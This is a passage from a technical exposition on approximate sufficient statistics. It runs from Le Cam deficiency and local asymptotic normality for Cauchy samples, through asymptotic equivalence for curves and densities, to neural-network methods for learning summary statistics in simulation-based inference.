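Mariucci calls a sequence of summaries asymptotically sufficient if the Le Cam distance between the summary and the data tends to zero as the sample grows. By this definition, the maximum likelihood estimate is asymptotically sufficient for the Cauchy family, but it is not exactly sufficient for any sample of two or more observations.

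The median converges to the true value but is not asymptotically sufficient, and it loses a fixed share of the information. Suppose we lose 1 if our estimate is off by more than 0.149, and nothing otherwise. In the normal approximation, the expected loss is 0.292 with the maximum likelihood estimate and 0.343 with the median. The difference of 0.051 is the median's deficiency in the limit of large samples. It does not shrink, because the ratio of the two standard errors is the same at every sample size.

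Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, measured how far a one-parameter family is from being exponential. His statistical curvature is zero for exponential families and positive for others. For a single Cauchy observation, its square is 5/2. Efron related curvature to the information that the maximum likelihood estimate loses. In large Cauchy samples, this loss equals the Fisher information in 2.5 observations and does not grow with the sample size, whereas the median loses about 19% of the sample's information. Storing the sharpness of the likelihood's peak along with the maximum likelihood estimate recovers nearly all of the information that the estimate loses.

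### Local asymptotic normality

The forgery relied on shifting the sample, which works only for location families. Le Cam's more general explanation is that many families look normal when we compare only nearby parameter values. Write θ = θ₀ + t/√n, so that with 100 readings t = 1 means a shift of 0.1. Expanding the Cauchy log-likelihood to second order gives

log L(θ₀ + t/√n) − log L(θ₀) ≈ tΔ − t²/4,

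where Δ is 1/√n times the sum of 2(xᵢ − θ₀)/(1 + (xᵢ − θ₀)²) over the readings. By the central limit theorem, Δ is approximately normal with variance 1/2 when θ = θ₀. Now take one reading Y from a normal distribution with mean t and variance 2. Its log-likelihood ratio is

t·(Y/2) − t²/4,

and at t = 0, Y/2 also has variance 1/2. Near θ₀, the whole Cauchy sample is therefore almost equivalent to one normal reading with an unknown mean. This property is called local asymptotic normality.

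*Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* (Pollard, 2000) gives a short proof that if the likelihood ratios converge in distribution, the experiments converge in Le Cam's sense for any finite set of values of t. This is weaker than convergence over all parameter values at once, but it is enough to show that, in large samples, no procedure can have a lower worst-case risk near θ₀ than the best procedure based on Y. In the problem above, the limit is 0.292, so no procedure can improve on the maximum likelihood estimate.

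For values of θ close to θ₀, the joint density is approximately

p(x₁; θ₀)⋯p(xₙ; θ₀) · exp( tΔ − t²/4 ),

an exponential family whose statistic is a sum over the readings. The sum depends on θ₀, however. Before the division by √n, a reading of 30 contributes 0.07 if θ₀ is 0 and 1 if θ₀ is 29. So we can use this summary only if we already know roughly where the peak is.

### Wentworth's approximate claim

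*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* asserts, without proving it, that the theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth calls the theorem's proof methods "smooth", meaning that small violations of the assumptions should lead to only small violations of the conclusion. Distributions with approximate short summaries on approximately sparse networks should then have approximately the exponential form.

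For Cauchy readings, the claim holds near a single parameter value, as the last formula shows, but not over the whole range of θ. In a one-term exponential family, the members between two densities p and q are proportional to p^λ q^(1−λ), with λ between 0 and 1. Halfway between normal distributions centred at −10 and 10, this gives the normal distribution centred at 0. Halfway between Cauchy distributions centred at −10 and 10, it gives a density with peaks near −10 and 10 that is only a fifth as high at 0. The Cauchy distribution centred at 0 peaks at 0, so it does not lie between the other two in this sense.

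A one-term exponential family also cannot come arbitrarily close to the Cauchy family. If a sequence of such families approached three Cauchy distributions in total variation, the relation between their members would carry over to the limit, but the Cauchy distributions do not satisfy it. The distance between the families therefore has a positive lower bound that does not depend on the sample size. The same is true for any fixed number of terms, because the Cauchy family has infinite rank. Yet the deficiency of the maximum likelihood estimate tends to zero as the sample grows, so one number can summarize a large sample almost perfectly even when the distributions of the individual readings are not close to exponential form.

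We can still find an exponential family close to the distribution of the whole sample, for every θ at once. In the forgery, let the estimate θ̂ have an exact normal distribution with mean θ and variance 2/n, independent of the spacing. The resulting density has the form

h(x) · exp( nθθ̂/2 − nθ²/4 ).

But the statistic θ̂ is not a sum over the readings, and the readings are no longer independent given θ. Wentworth's theorem is about individual variables and their parents, and this approximation does not give an exponential form for individual variables.

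The claim can fail even for two readings. Let R round a number to the nearest whole number, and summarize x₁ and x₂ by

T = R(100x₁) + ½ + arctan(x₂)/π.

For the readings 3.1416 and 2.7183, T is about 314.888. The whole part gives the first reading to the nearest hundredth, and the fraction gives the second exactly. We can make T differentiable by replacing each jump of R with a steep ramp that takes up a thousandth of the step. To simulate the first reading, we choose a point at random within the right interval of length 0.01. The Cauchy density changes by at most about 1 per cent over such an interval, so the deficiency is below 0.01 for every θ. Finer rounding makes the deficiency as small as we like, and similar codes work for more readings. Differentiability therefore no longer excludes such codes, as it does in the exact theorem, once we allow a small error.

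### What a quantitative version would have to specify

An approximate version of the theorem would need a measure of size other than the number of components. It could limit how fast the summary changes with the data, or count bits. *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Hayashi, 2016) counts bits. For n draws from a distribution with d free probabilities, storing the exact counts takes about d log n bits. If we allow a small error in the estimated distribution, (d/2) log n bits are enough, because roughly the last half of each count's digits is sampling noise. No code can do substantially better. For a million rolls of a die, the approximate version takes about 50 bits instead of 100, apart from a constant.

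The theorem would also have to state the loss on a suitable scale. The number of readings lost is more informative about the family than the share of the data lost, because the share tends to zero for any family with finite curvature. The Cauchy estimate, for example, loses 2.5 readings, which is 2.5 per cent of a sample of 100 but 0.00025 per cent of a sample of a million. In regular one-parameter families, the number of readings an efficient estimate loses is at least the square of Efron's curvature, so if it loses only a hundredth of a reading in large samples, the curvature at that θ is at most 0.1. This is a stability result of a kind, but it is local and covers only independent, identically distributed readings.

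For networks, we would have to define approximate factorization. Suppose a thousand normal readings with variance 1 share a disturbance with variance 0.001. Any two readings have a correlation of about 0.001, so each pair is almost independent. Yet the disturbance doubles the variance of the mean, and the joint distribution is about 0.17 in total variation from what it would be without the disturbance. Bounding the dependence across each missing connection is therefore not enough, because a large network has so many missing connections.

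Finally, the theorem would have to specify the range of θ, whether the exponential form applies to single variables or to the joint distribution, and how the error bounds depend on n and D. Nobody seems to have published such a theorem, even for independent readings.

### Unknown curves and densities

So far the unknown has been a single number. In 1996, two papers extended Le Cam's approach to problems in which the unknown is a function.

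Brown and Low (1996), in *Asymptotic equivalence of nonparametric regression and white noise*, considered measurements of an unknown curve f at n points. Suppose the points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and each measurement has an independent normal error with variance 1. Their idealized counterpart is a continuous record

Z(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) ds + B(t)/√n,

where B is Brownian motion, the path of a continuous random walk. Brown and Low proved that the Le Cam distance between the two experiments tends to zero if the possible curves are bounded and smooth enough.

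If f were constant between measuring points, the n increments of Z would be sufficient for the record, and after rescaling they would have the same distribution as the measurements. The error therefore comes from replacing f with a step function fₙ, and it vanishes if

n ∫ (f − fₙ)² dt → 0

uniformly over the possible curves. Suppose f changes by at most a constant times d^α over any distance d, which is called a Hölder condition with exponent α. On intervals of length 1/n, f and fₙ differ by about n^(−α) at most, so the expression is of order n^(1−2α). It tends to zero if α is greater than 1/2.

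Equivalence can fail at α = 1/2. For example, a curve can be zero at every measuring point and arch up to a height of 1/√n between neighboring points. It is impossible to tell this curve from a flat line using the measurements, but it shifts the endpoint Z(1) by about 0.64 standard deviations, however large n is.

Nussbaum (1996), in *Asymptotic equivalence of density estimation and Gaussian white noise*, proved the corresponding result for n independent readings from an unknown density f on the interval from 0 to 1. The equivalent record has √f in place of f, and its noise has variance 1/(4n). The square root evens out the noise when we sort the readings into many narrow bins. A count that averages 100 has a standard deviation of about 10, and one that averages 400 has about 20, but their square roots both have a standard deviation of about 1/2. Nussbaum and Klemelä (1998), in *Constructive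 asymptotic equivalence of density estimation and Gaussian white noise*, turned this into a procedure in which we take the square roots of suitably scaled bin frequencies, add a small random distortion, and treat the results as normally distributed measurements of a curve.

Nussbaum assumed a Hölder exponent α above 1/2 and a density bounded below by a positive constant. Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2016), in *The Le Cam distance between density estimation, Poisson processes and Gaussian white noise*, found that under these conditions, for α up to 1, the squared distance is of order n^((1−2α)/(2α+1)). At α = 1, the distance falls as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many readings. At α = 0.6, halving it takes about four million times as many. Asymptotic equivalence may therefore be of little use at realistic sample sizes.

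They also determined how small the density may become before equivalence fails. Few readings fall where f is close to zero, but the idealized record covers that region with the same noise as everywhere else. For α = 1, equivalence fails if the density can drop to about 1/√n. As with the Cauchy sample, the approximation can be much better locally. If a first estimate shows that the density is not small anywhere, we can consider only densities near that estimate, and the distance over this smaller set may shrink faster.

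### Why the normal experiment stays infinite-dimensional

For the Cauchy family, the equivalent normal experiment was a single reading. For an unknown density, the log-likelihood of the record Y, relative to a record of pure noise, is

4n ∫ √f dY − 2n.

This has the exponential form, but the parameter is the whole function √f and the statistic is the whole path. If we expand √f in a Fourier series, we observe each of its infinitely many coefficients with independent normal noise of variance 1/(4n). Any fixed number of these observations would miss some features of the density, so approximate normality does not make the summary short.

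For any given n, a finite summary can still be accurate enough. Mariucci, following Andrew Carter, starts a proof of a version of Nussbaum's theorem by replacing the readings with their counts in m equal bins. We can simulate the readings from the counts by placing each bin's readings uniformly at random within the bin. If the density has a slope of at most 1, then a million readings can be replaced by 10,000 counts, a hundredth as many numbers, with a total variation error of at most about 0.02.

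The number of bins has to grow faster than √n for such densities, and faster than n^(1/(2α)) for a Hölder exponent α up to 1. The latter rate is slower than n only if α is above 1/2. Diaconis's other suggestion, a summary that grows with the data, works here too because we allow a small error.

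## Simulated data and summaries learned by neural networks

We could write down the likelihood for the Cauchy readings and the unknown densities, but many scientific models exist only as computer programs. An epidemic simulator, for example, takes an infection rate and a recovery rate and produces a random series of daily case counts. To compute the probability of one series, we would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden chain of infections that could have produced it, which is rarely feasible. Without a likelihood, we can't find a sufficient statistic by factorization, but we can run the simulator as often as we like and train a neural network on the output.

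### Why the summary has to be short

The simplest way to use a simulator for inference is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). We draw a parameter value from the prior, run the simulator with it, and keep the value if the simulated data resemble the observed data. The values we keep are roughly a sample from the posterior. Two random series of 100 numbers almost never resemble each other closely, so we compare summaries of the data and accept any difference below a tolerance ε. The error caused by the tolerance vanishes as ε shrinks to 0, but the error caused by the information that the summary discards remains even at ε = 0.

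Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, calculate how the number of simulations needed grows with the length of the summary. With d components and a small tolerance ε, the share of simulations we can keep is proportional to ε^d. Halving the tolerance halves this share for one component, but divides it by about 1,000 for ten. With the best choice of tolerance, cutting the excess squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many simulations for one component, 100 times as many for four and 100,000 times as many for sixteen. Interleaving the digits of several components to form a single number does not help, because comparing ten components to two digits each would mean matching twenty digits of that number, which happens just as rarely.

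### Predicting the posterior mean

Fearnhead and Prangle ask only that the summary lead to accurate point estimates. Under squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean E[θ | x]. They prove that if we use it as the summary, ABC gives the same posterior mean as the full data when the tolerance goes to zero. We can learn it from simulations, because it is the function S that minimizes the average of ‖S(x) − θ‖². Their procedure has four steps:

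1. If the prior is vague, run ABC with any reasonable summary to find the plausible region.
2. Simulate many pairs of parameters and data from that region.
3. Regress the parameters on functions of the data, such as the readings and their powers.
4. Run ABC with the fitted regression as the summary.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Summary Statistic for Approximate Bayesian Computation via Deep Neural Network*, replaced the linear regression with a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. They tested it on a 10 × 10 Ising grid without a field, where the sum S* of the products of neighbouring spins is sufficient for the interaction strength θ. They used an exponential prior with mean 0.441 and trained on a million simulated grids. The typical error in predicting θ was 0.232 for this network, 0.254 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.441 for a linear regression on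 the spins.

The regression's error of 0.441 equals the standard deviation of the prior, so it learned nothing. Flipping every spin leaves the probability of a grid unchanged, so no single spin is correlated with θ. But the deep network's output rose with S* almost everywhere.

This is the right behaviour, because in this model the posterior mean is sufficient. Jiang and colleagues note that the posterior is proportional to

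π(θ)/Z(θ) · exp(θS*),

where π is the prior. This is an exponential family with the roles exchanged, in which θ is the data and S* the parameter. The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to S* is therefore the posterior variance, which is positive. Different values of S* give different posterior means, so we can recover S* from the posterior mean.

### When the posterior mean is not sufficient

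Suppose the readings are normal with mean θ² and variance 1, and the prior is symmetric about zero. The sum of the readings is sufficient, but the posterior mean is zero for every data set because θ and −θ are always equally probable. A perfectly trained network would therefore output a constant, and ABC with this summary would return the prior.

Jiang and colleagues state that the posterior mean is minimal sufficient in an exponential family. Their argument requires an exponent linear in θ, which this example lacks. If we predict θ² instead, the posterior mean of θ² is sufficient. The posterior mean fails for a different reason when an instrument's standard deviation equals the quantity it measures. That model has one parameter, but a sufficient statistic needs two sums, and the posterior mean is only one number.

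We can lose less information by predicting several functions of θ. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the list of functions grows while the tolerance shrinks at a suitable rate, the ABC posterior converges to the true posterior.

They also tested a moving-average model, in which each reading is a random shock plus θ₁ times the previous shock and θ₂ times the one before that. With normal shocks, one can compute the exact posterior for comparison. The usual summary consists of two autocovariances, the average products of readings one step and two steps apart. For one series of 100 readings, the results were:

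| Posterior | Standard deviation of θ₂ | Correlation of θ₁ and θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.110 | 0.70 |
| ABC with the learned summary | 0.141 | 0.48 |
| ABC with two autocovariances | 0.211 | 0.26 |

The learned summary was also better on average over 100 series. It still made the posterior too wide, though the tolerance may account for some of the extra width. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the autocorrelation function as a sufficient statistic for such normal models. When the variance of the shocks is known, the autocovariances at all lags are sufficient, apart from effects at the ends of the series, but the first two alone are not.

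Networks that predict parameters remain a popular way to learn summaries. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) lists them among the most common, and *Simulation-based inference of yeast centromeres* (2025) trains a network to estimate the posterior mean for one of its ABC methods.

### Maximizing mutual information

The mutual information I(θ; s) measures how much a summary s reduces our uncertainty about θ on average. Processing data cannot add information about θ, so I(θ; S(x)) is at most I(θ; x), and the two are equal exactly when S is sufficient in the Bayesian sense. *Neural Approximate Sufficient Statistics for Implicit Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a network to maximize I(θ; S(x)). If no network of the chosen size can reach I(θ; x), even the best one does not compute a sufficient statistic.

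To avoid computing the mutual information itself, Chen and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to tell real pairs from fake ones. Real pairs consist of a parameter and the summary of data simulated from it. Shuffling the parameters produces the fake pairs. The critic gives each pair a score T, and both networks adjust their weights to maximize

(average of −log(1 + e^(−T)) over real pairs) − (average of log(1 + e^T) over fake pairs).

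For a given summary, the best possible score is log[p(s | θ)/p(s)], which is the log-likelihood of θ plus a term that does not depend on θ. Losing information about θ makes real and fake pairs harder to tell apart, so a sufficient summary maximizes the objective.

The method was tested on an 8 × 8 Ising grid with a known field and an unknown interaction strength, using 10,000 simulations. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated and true posteriors, averaged over five runs. The divergence is zero if the two posteriors are identical.

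| Method | Input | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | Exact sufficient statistic | 0.008 |
| ABC | Learned summary | 0.046 |
| Network for the likelihood of the summary | Exact sufficient statistic | 0.007 |
| Network for the likelihood of the summary | Learned summary | 0.015 |
| Network for the likelihood ratio | All 64 spins | 0.083 |
| Network for the posterior | All 64 spins | 0.058 |

A newer version of the posterior network reached 0.030. The learned summary did not always lower the divergence. For 200 readings from a two-dimensional distribution with three parameters, the best divergence with the summary was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the posterior network without it.

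Chen and colleagues also trained a posterior-mean network on the Ising grids, and its output hardly depended on S*. They take this as confirmation that posterior means lose information, but the exact posterior mean does determine S* in this model. Jiang and colleagues' argument still applies, because a known field adds only a factor that doesn't contain the unknown parameter. The network must therefore have approximated the posterior mean poorly. Jiang and colleagues' network may have succeeded because they had a hundred times as many simulated grids.

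Posterior means need not be sufficient, as the θ² example shows. Chen and colleagues' proof of this is incomplete, because it relies only on squared error and mutual information having different formulas, and different formulas can have the same optimum.

### Maximizing Fisher information

If we already know θ roughly, we can look for a summary that works near one value θ*. The derivative of the log-likelihood at θ*, called the score, keeps all the Fisher information there. Charnock, Lavaux and Wandelt (2018), in *Automatic physical inference with information maximizing neural networks*, approximate such a summary without a likelihood. They run the simulator at θ* and slightly to either side of it. For one parameter, their network maximizes

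(rate of change of the mean of S with θ)² / (variance of S).

The rate of change equals the covariance of S with the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio can't exceed the Fisher information, and the two are equal only if S is a constant multiple of the score plus another constant.

Chen and colleagues object that such summaries are sufficient only locally. For a single reading x from a Cauchy distribution, the score at θ* = 0 is 2x/(1 + x²), which is the same for x = 0.1 and x = 10. The score therefore cannot distinguish these readings, although they give very different evidence about where the distribution peaks. A reading of 0.1 is about 98 times less likely if the peak is at 10 than if it is at 0, while a reading of 10 is 101 times more likely.

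### Training the summary and the posterior together

We can also train a summary network S along with a posterior network, which turns the summary into a probability density q(θ | S(x)). Both networks minimize the average of −log q(θ | S(x)) over simulated pairs. This average exceeds its lowest possible value by

[ I(θ; x) − I(θ; S(x)) ] + average relative entropy of p(θ | S(x)) to q(θ | S(x)).

The bracket is the information the summary loses, and the other term is the error of the posterior network. *Two-way Guidance* (2026) divides the error in posterior learning in the same way. If q can represent any density and some summary network is sufficient, the optimal summary is sufficient. Otherwise the summary keeps only what q can use. For example, if q is always a normal density with fixed variance centred on S(x), then −log q is a multiple of the squared error plus a constant, and the optimal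 S(x) is the posterior mean.

*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Li and Tang, 2026) extends joint training to posterior networks that produce samples but no density. It compares distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which we can estimate from samples and, for suitable kernels, is zero only when the distributions are identical.

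One of their tests has five parameters, two of which affect the data only through their squares. The posterior has four symmetric peaks, so the posterior means of those two parameters are always zero. With 100 observations, the squared MMD from the true posterior was 0.023 for one of their joint methods and 0.025 for joint training with densities. It was 0.099 for both the posterior-mean summary and a posterior network given the raw data.

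Another test suggests that a summary can be good even when the posterior network is not. Li and Tang trained on just 768 runs of an epidemic simulator. With density-based training, the 95 per cent intervals for the infection rate contained the true value in 68 per cent of 500 trials. When they kept the learned summary but refined the posterior with ABC, this rose to 88 per cent.

### Networks that ignore order

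If the observations are exchangeable, the summary should not depend on their order. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Zaheer and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, built it into the architecture:

S(x) = ρ( φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ) ),

where φ and ρ are networks. For an exponential family, φ can be the statistic T, and ρ has nothing left to do. Every continuous function of n numbers that ignores their order also has this form, because φ(x) = (x, x², …, xⁿ) produces n power sums, which determine the sorted sample.

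*On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff et al., 2019) shows that the sum φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ) may need n components even if the final output is one number. Suppose that φ and ρ are continuous and that applying ρ to the sum gives the maximum of any n numbers between 0 and 1. Subtracting φ of the maximum from the sum and adding φ(0) gives the sum for a sample in which 0 replaces the largest number. Applying ρ to this new sum gives the second largest number, and repeating these steps recovers the whole sorted sample. By the topological fact that Koopman used, a continuous function with fewer than n components cannot determine the whole sorted sample.

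For the bus waits, then, one number is sufficient, but a network of this kind needs a sum as wide as the sample to compute it exactly. To approximate it, one component is enough. With φ(x) = x²⁰, the waits 2, 7 and 4 give

(2²⁰ + 7²⁰ + 4²⁰)^(1/20) ≈ 7.000005.

Some functions are harder to approximate. In 2022, Wagstaff and colleagues found functions for which a network one component too narrow has a worst-case error no lower than that of a constant function.

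In a time series, order matters. Wiqvist and colleagues (2019) designed a network for Markov chains with the symmetry of partial exchangeability:

S(x) = ρ( x₁, φ(x₁, x₂) + φ(x₂, x₃) + … + φ(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ).

For the hourly cellar temperatures, φ(x, x′) = (xx′, x²) gives exactly the two sufficient sums. If each value depends on the previous k, φ takes k + 1 consecutive values and ρ takes the first k. Wiqvist and colleagues report that this architecture gave more reliable posteriors than earlier networks, even with less training data. The moving-average model is not a Markov chain of any order, so the architecture can only approximate its structure.

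### Exponential families with learned statistics

Pacchiardi and Dutta (2020), in *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*, approximate the simulator's likelihood by

p(x | θ) = exp( η(θ)·f(x) ) / Z(θ),

where η and f are both networks, and one component of f serves as log h(x). They use f(x) as the summary for ABC, or sample directly from the posterior that this approximation implies.

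Maximum likelihood training would require Z(θ), which is as hard to compute here as in the Ising model. They use score matching instead, which fits the slope of log p in x rather than p itself. (This score is a derivative in the data, not in the parameter.) Z(θ) does not depend on x, so it drops out. The slope of the true density is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective. We are left with minimizing the average over simulated data of

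½(∂ log p/∂x)² + ∂² log p/∂x²,

summed over the components of x. If we fit exp(−ax²/2) to readings with mean zero, for instance, this expression is a²x²/2 − a. Its average is smallest when a is one divided by the average of x², as it should be.

Slopes do not depend on the relative weight of separate regions, so in Dudley's example of readings from two intervals, score matching cannot estimate how probable each interval is. This version of the method does not apply to Ising spins, which are discrete and so have no slopes.

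Pacchiardi and Dutta chose exponential families because they are the most general class with sufficient statistics of fixed size. This is true for repeated independent observations under the classical theorem's conditions, but a simulator often produces one long, dependent record. In the earlier example of mean-zero readings that share a random variance, the sum of squares is sufficient for the scale s, but the log-density contains the term log(1 + Σx²/(3s²)), which no finite dot product η(s)·f(x) can reproduce. A learned exponential family would therefore need more and more components to approximate this model, even though its sufficient statistic is a single number.

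Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that exponential families can approximate any conditional density if the number of components can grow without limit. Pacchiardi and Dutta caution that this result does not account for the difficulty of training, which probably increases with the number of components.

### Choosing the number of components

Chen and colleagues suggest giving the learned summary twice as many components as the model has parameters. They reason that an exponential family needs one statistic per parameter, and that doubling leaves a margin. But the greenhouse model needed five sums for two parameters, and the alarm with ten possible faults needed 1,033 counts for ten parameters.

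The rule happens to be exact in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, where a quantity x drifts towards the level m = e^(θ₂) at the rate θ₁, with normal noise of known variance. If Δx is the change in x over one step, the log-likelihood contains the sums of Δx, xΔx, x and x², with coefficients proportional to θ₁m, θ₁, θ₁²m and θ₁², so the two parameters require four sums.

Li and Tang also use a summary with twice as many dimensions as there are parameters, and add a penalty that encourages the posterior network to rely on only a few directions in it. In the test with four peaks, five numbers are sufficient. The network had ten outputs, and five directions accounted for more than 95 per cent of their variance. This is encouraging, but a direction in which the outputs vary little can still matter for the posterior.

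Li and Tang also bound the number of training simulations. For exponential families with bounded, smooth statistics, the number required for a given accuracy grows only as a power of n, the number of observations in each data set. General theory would suggest exponential growth if we treated the data as n unrelated inputs. For other smooth models, they rely on the approximate normality of the posterior in large samples, as Le Cam did. One network output per parameter is then enough for an error of order (log n)/n on a suitably scaled measure. With one parameter and single-number observations, their bound grows roughly as n^3.5, so doubling n multiplies it by about 11. This guarantee applies to the best-fitting network, which training may not find.

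### Checking for lost information

We can compare a learned summary with the exact statistic only in models like the Ising grid. For other simulators, people often check calibration, for example whether 90 per cent intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The prior always passes this test, as Fearnhead and Prangle point out, so a summary that discarded everything would pass too.

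The formula for joint training suggests a more direct check. We train a second posterior network that receives both the summary and another feature of the data, such as the largest reading. If its average loss on new simulations is clearly lower, and we have trained the first network well, the summary has lost information. If the loss is no lower, that doesn't prove the summary is sufficient, because the feature may be irrelevant or the second network may have failed to use it.

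### When the simulator is wrong

A summary learned from simulations is at best sufficient for the simulator's model. If real data differ from anything the simulator produces, the network may give an arbitrary summary, and the posterior network may then produce a posterior concentrated on the wrong parameter values. A minimal summary can also hide the mismatch, just as the laboratory could not tell from the sum and the sum of squares whether its readings were normal.

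Redundant components of a summary can help reveal that a simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulator produces 100 normal readings with unknown mean and variance 1. The sample mean is sufficient, so the median adds no information about the unknown mean. But if the real data have mean 5.6 and median 5.0, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, because the root-mean-square difference between the two under the model is only about 0.08. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes a general check of this kind, due to Mao and colleagues. We infer the parameters from one part of the summary and check whether the other part is surprising given the result. The answer can depend on which part we use first.

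We can also draw parameters from the estimated posterior, run the simulator again and compare the output with the real data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a mismatch may mean either a wrong simulator or poor inference, and this comparison can't distinguish them. The result also depends on which features of the data we compare.

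Li and Tang tried their methods on real radio measurements with a simulator known to be wrong. There were 100 signals of 801 points each, and four parameters. They measured how far the average predicted signal was from the average observed one:

| Method | Before refinement | After refinement with ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mean summary | 8.94 | – |
| Robust training | 6.48 | – |
| Joint training with densities | 5.02 | 4.61 |
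| Joint training with samples | 5.08 | 4.12 |

The robust method of Huang and colleagues (2023) adds a penalty during training that keeps the summary of the real data within the range of the simulated summaries. Li and Tang's refinement predicted the signal better without such a penalty. They suggest that summary networks handle unfamiliar data better than posterior networks do. However, the result comes from a single set of measurements, and it does not show which method estimated the parameters best, because their correct values are unknown.
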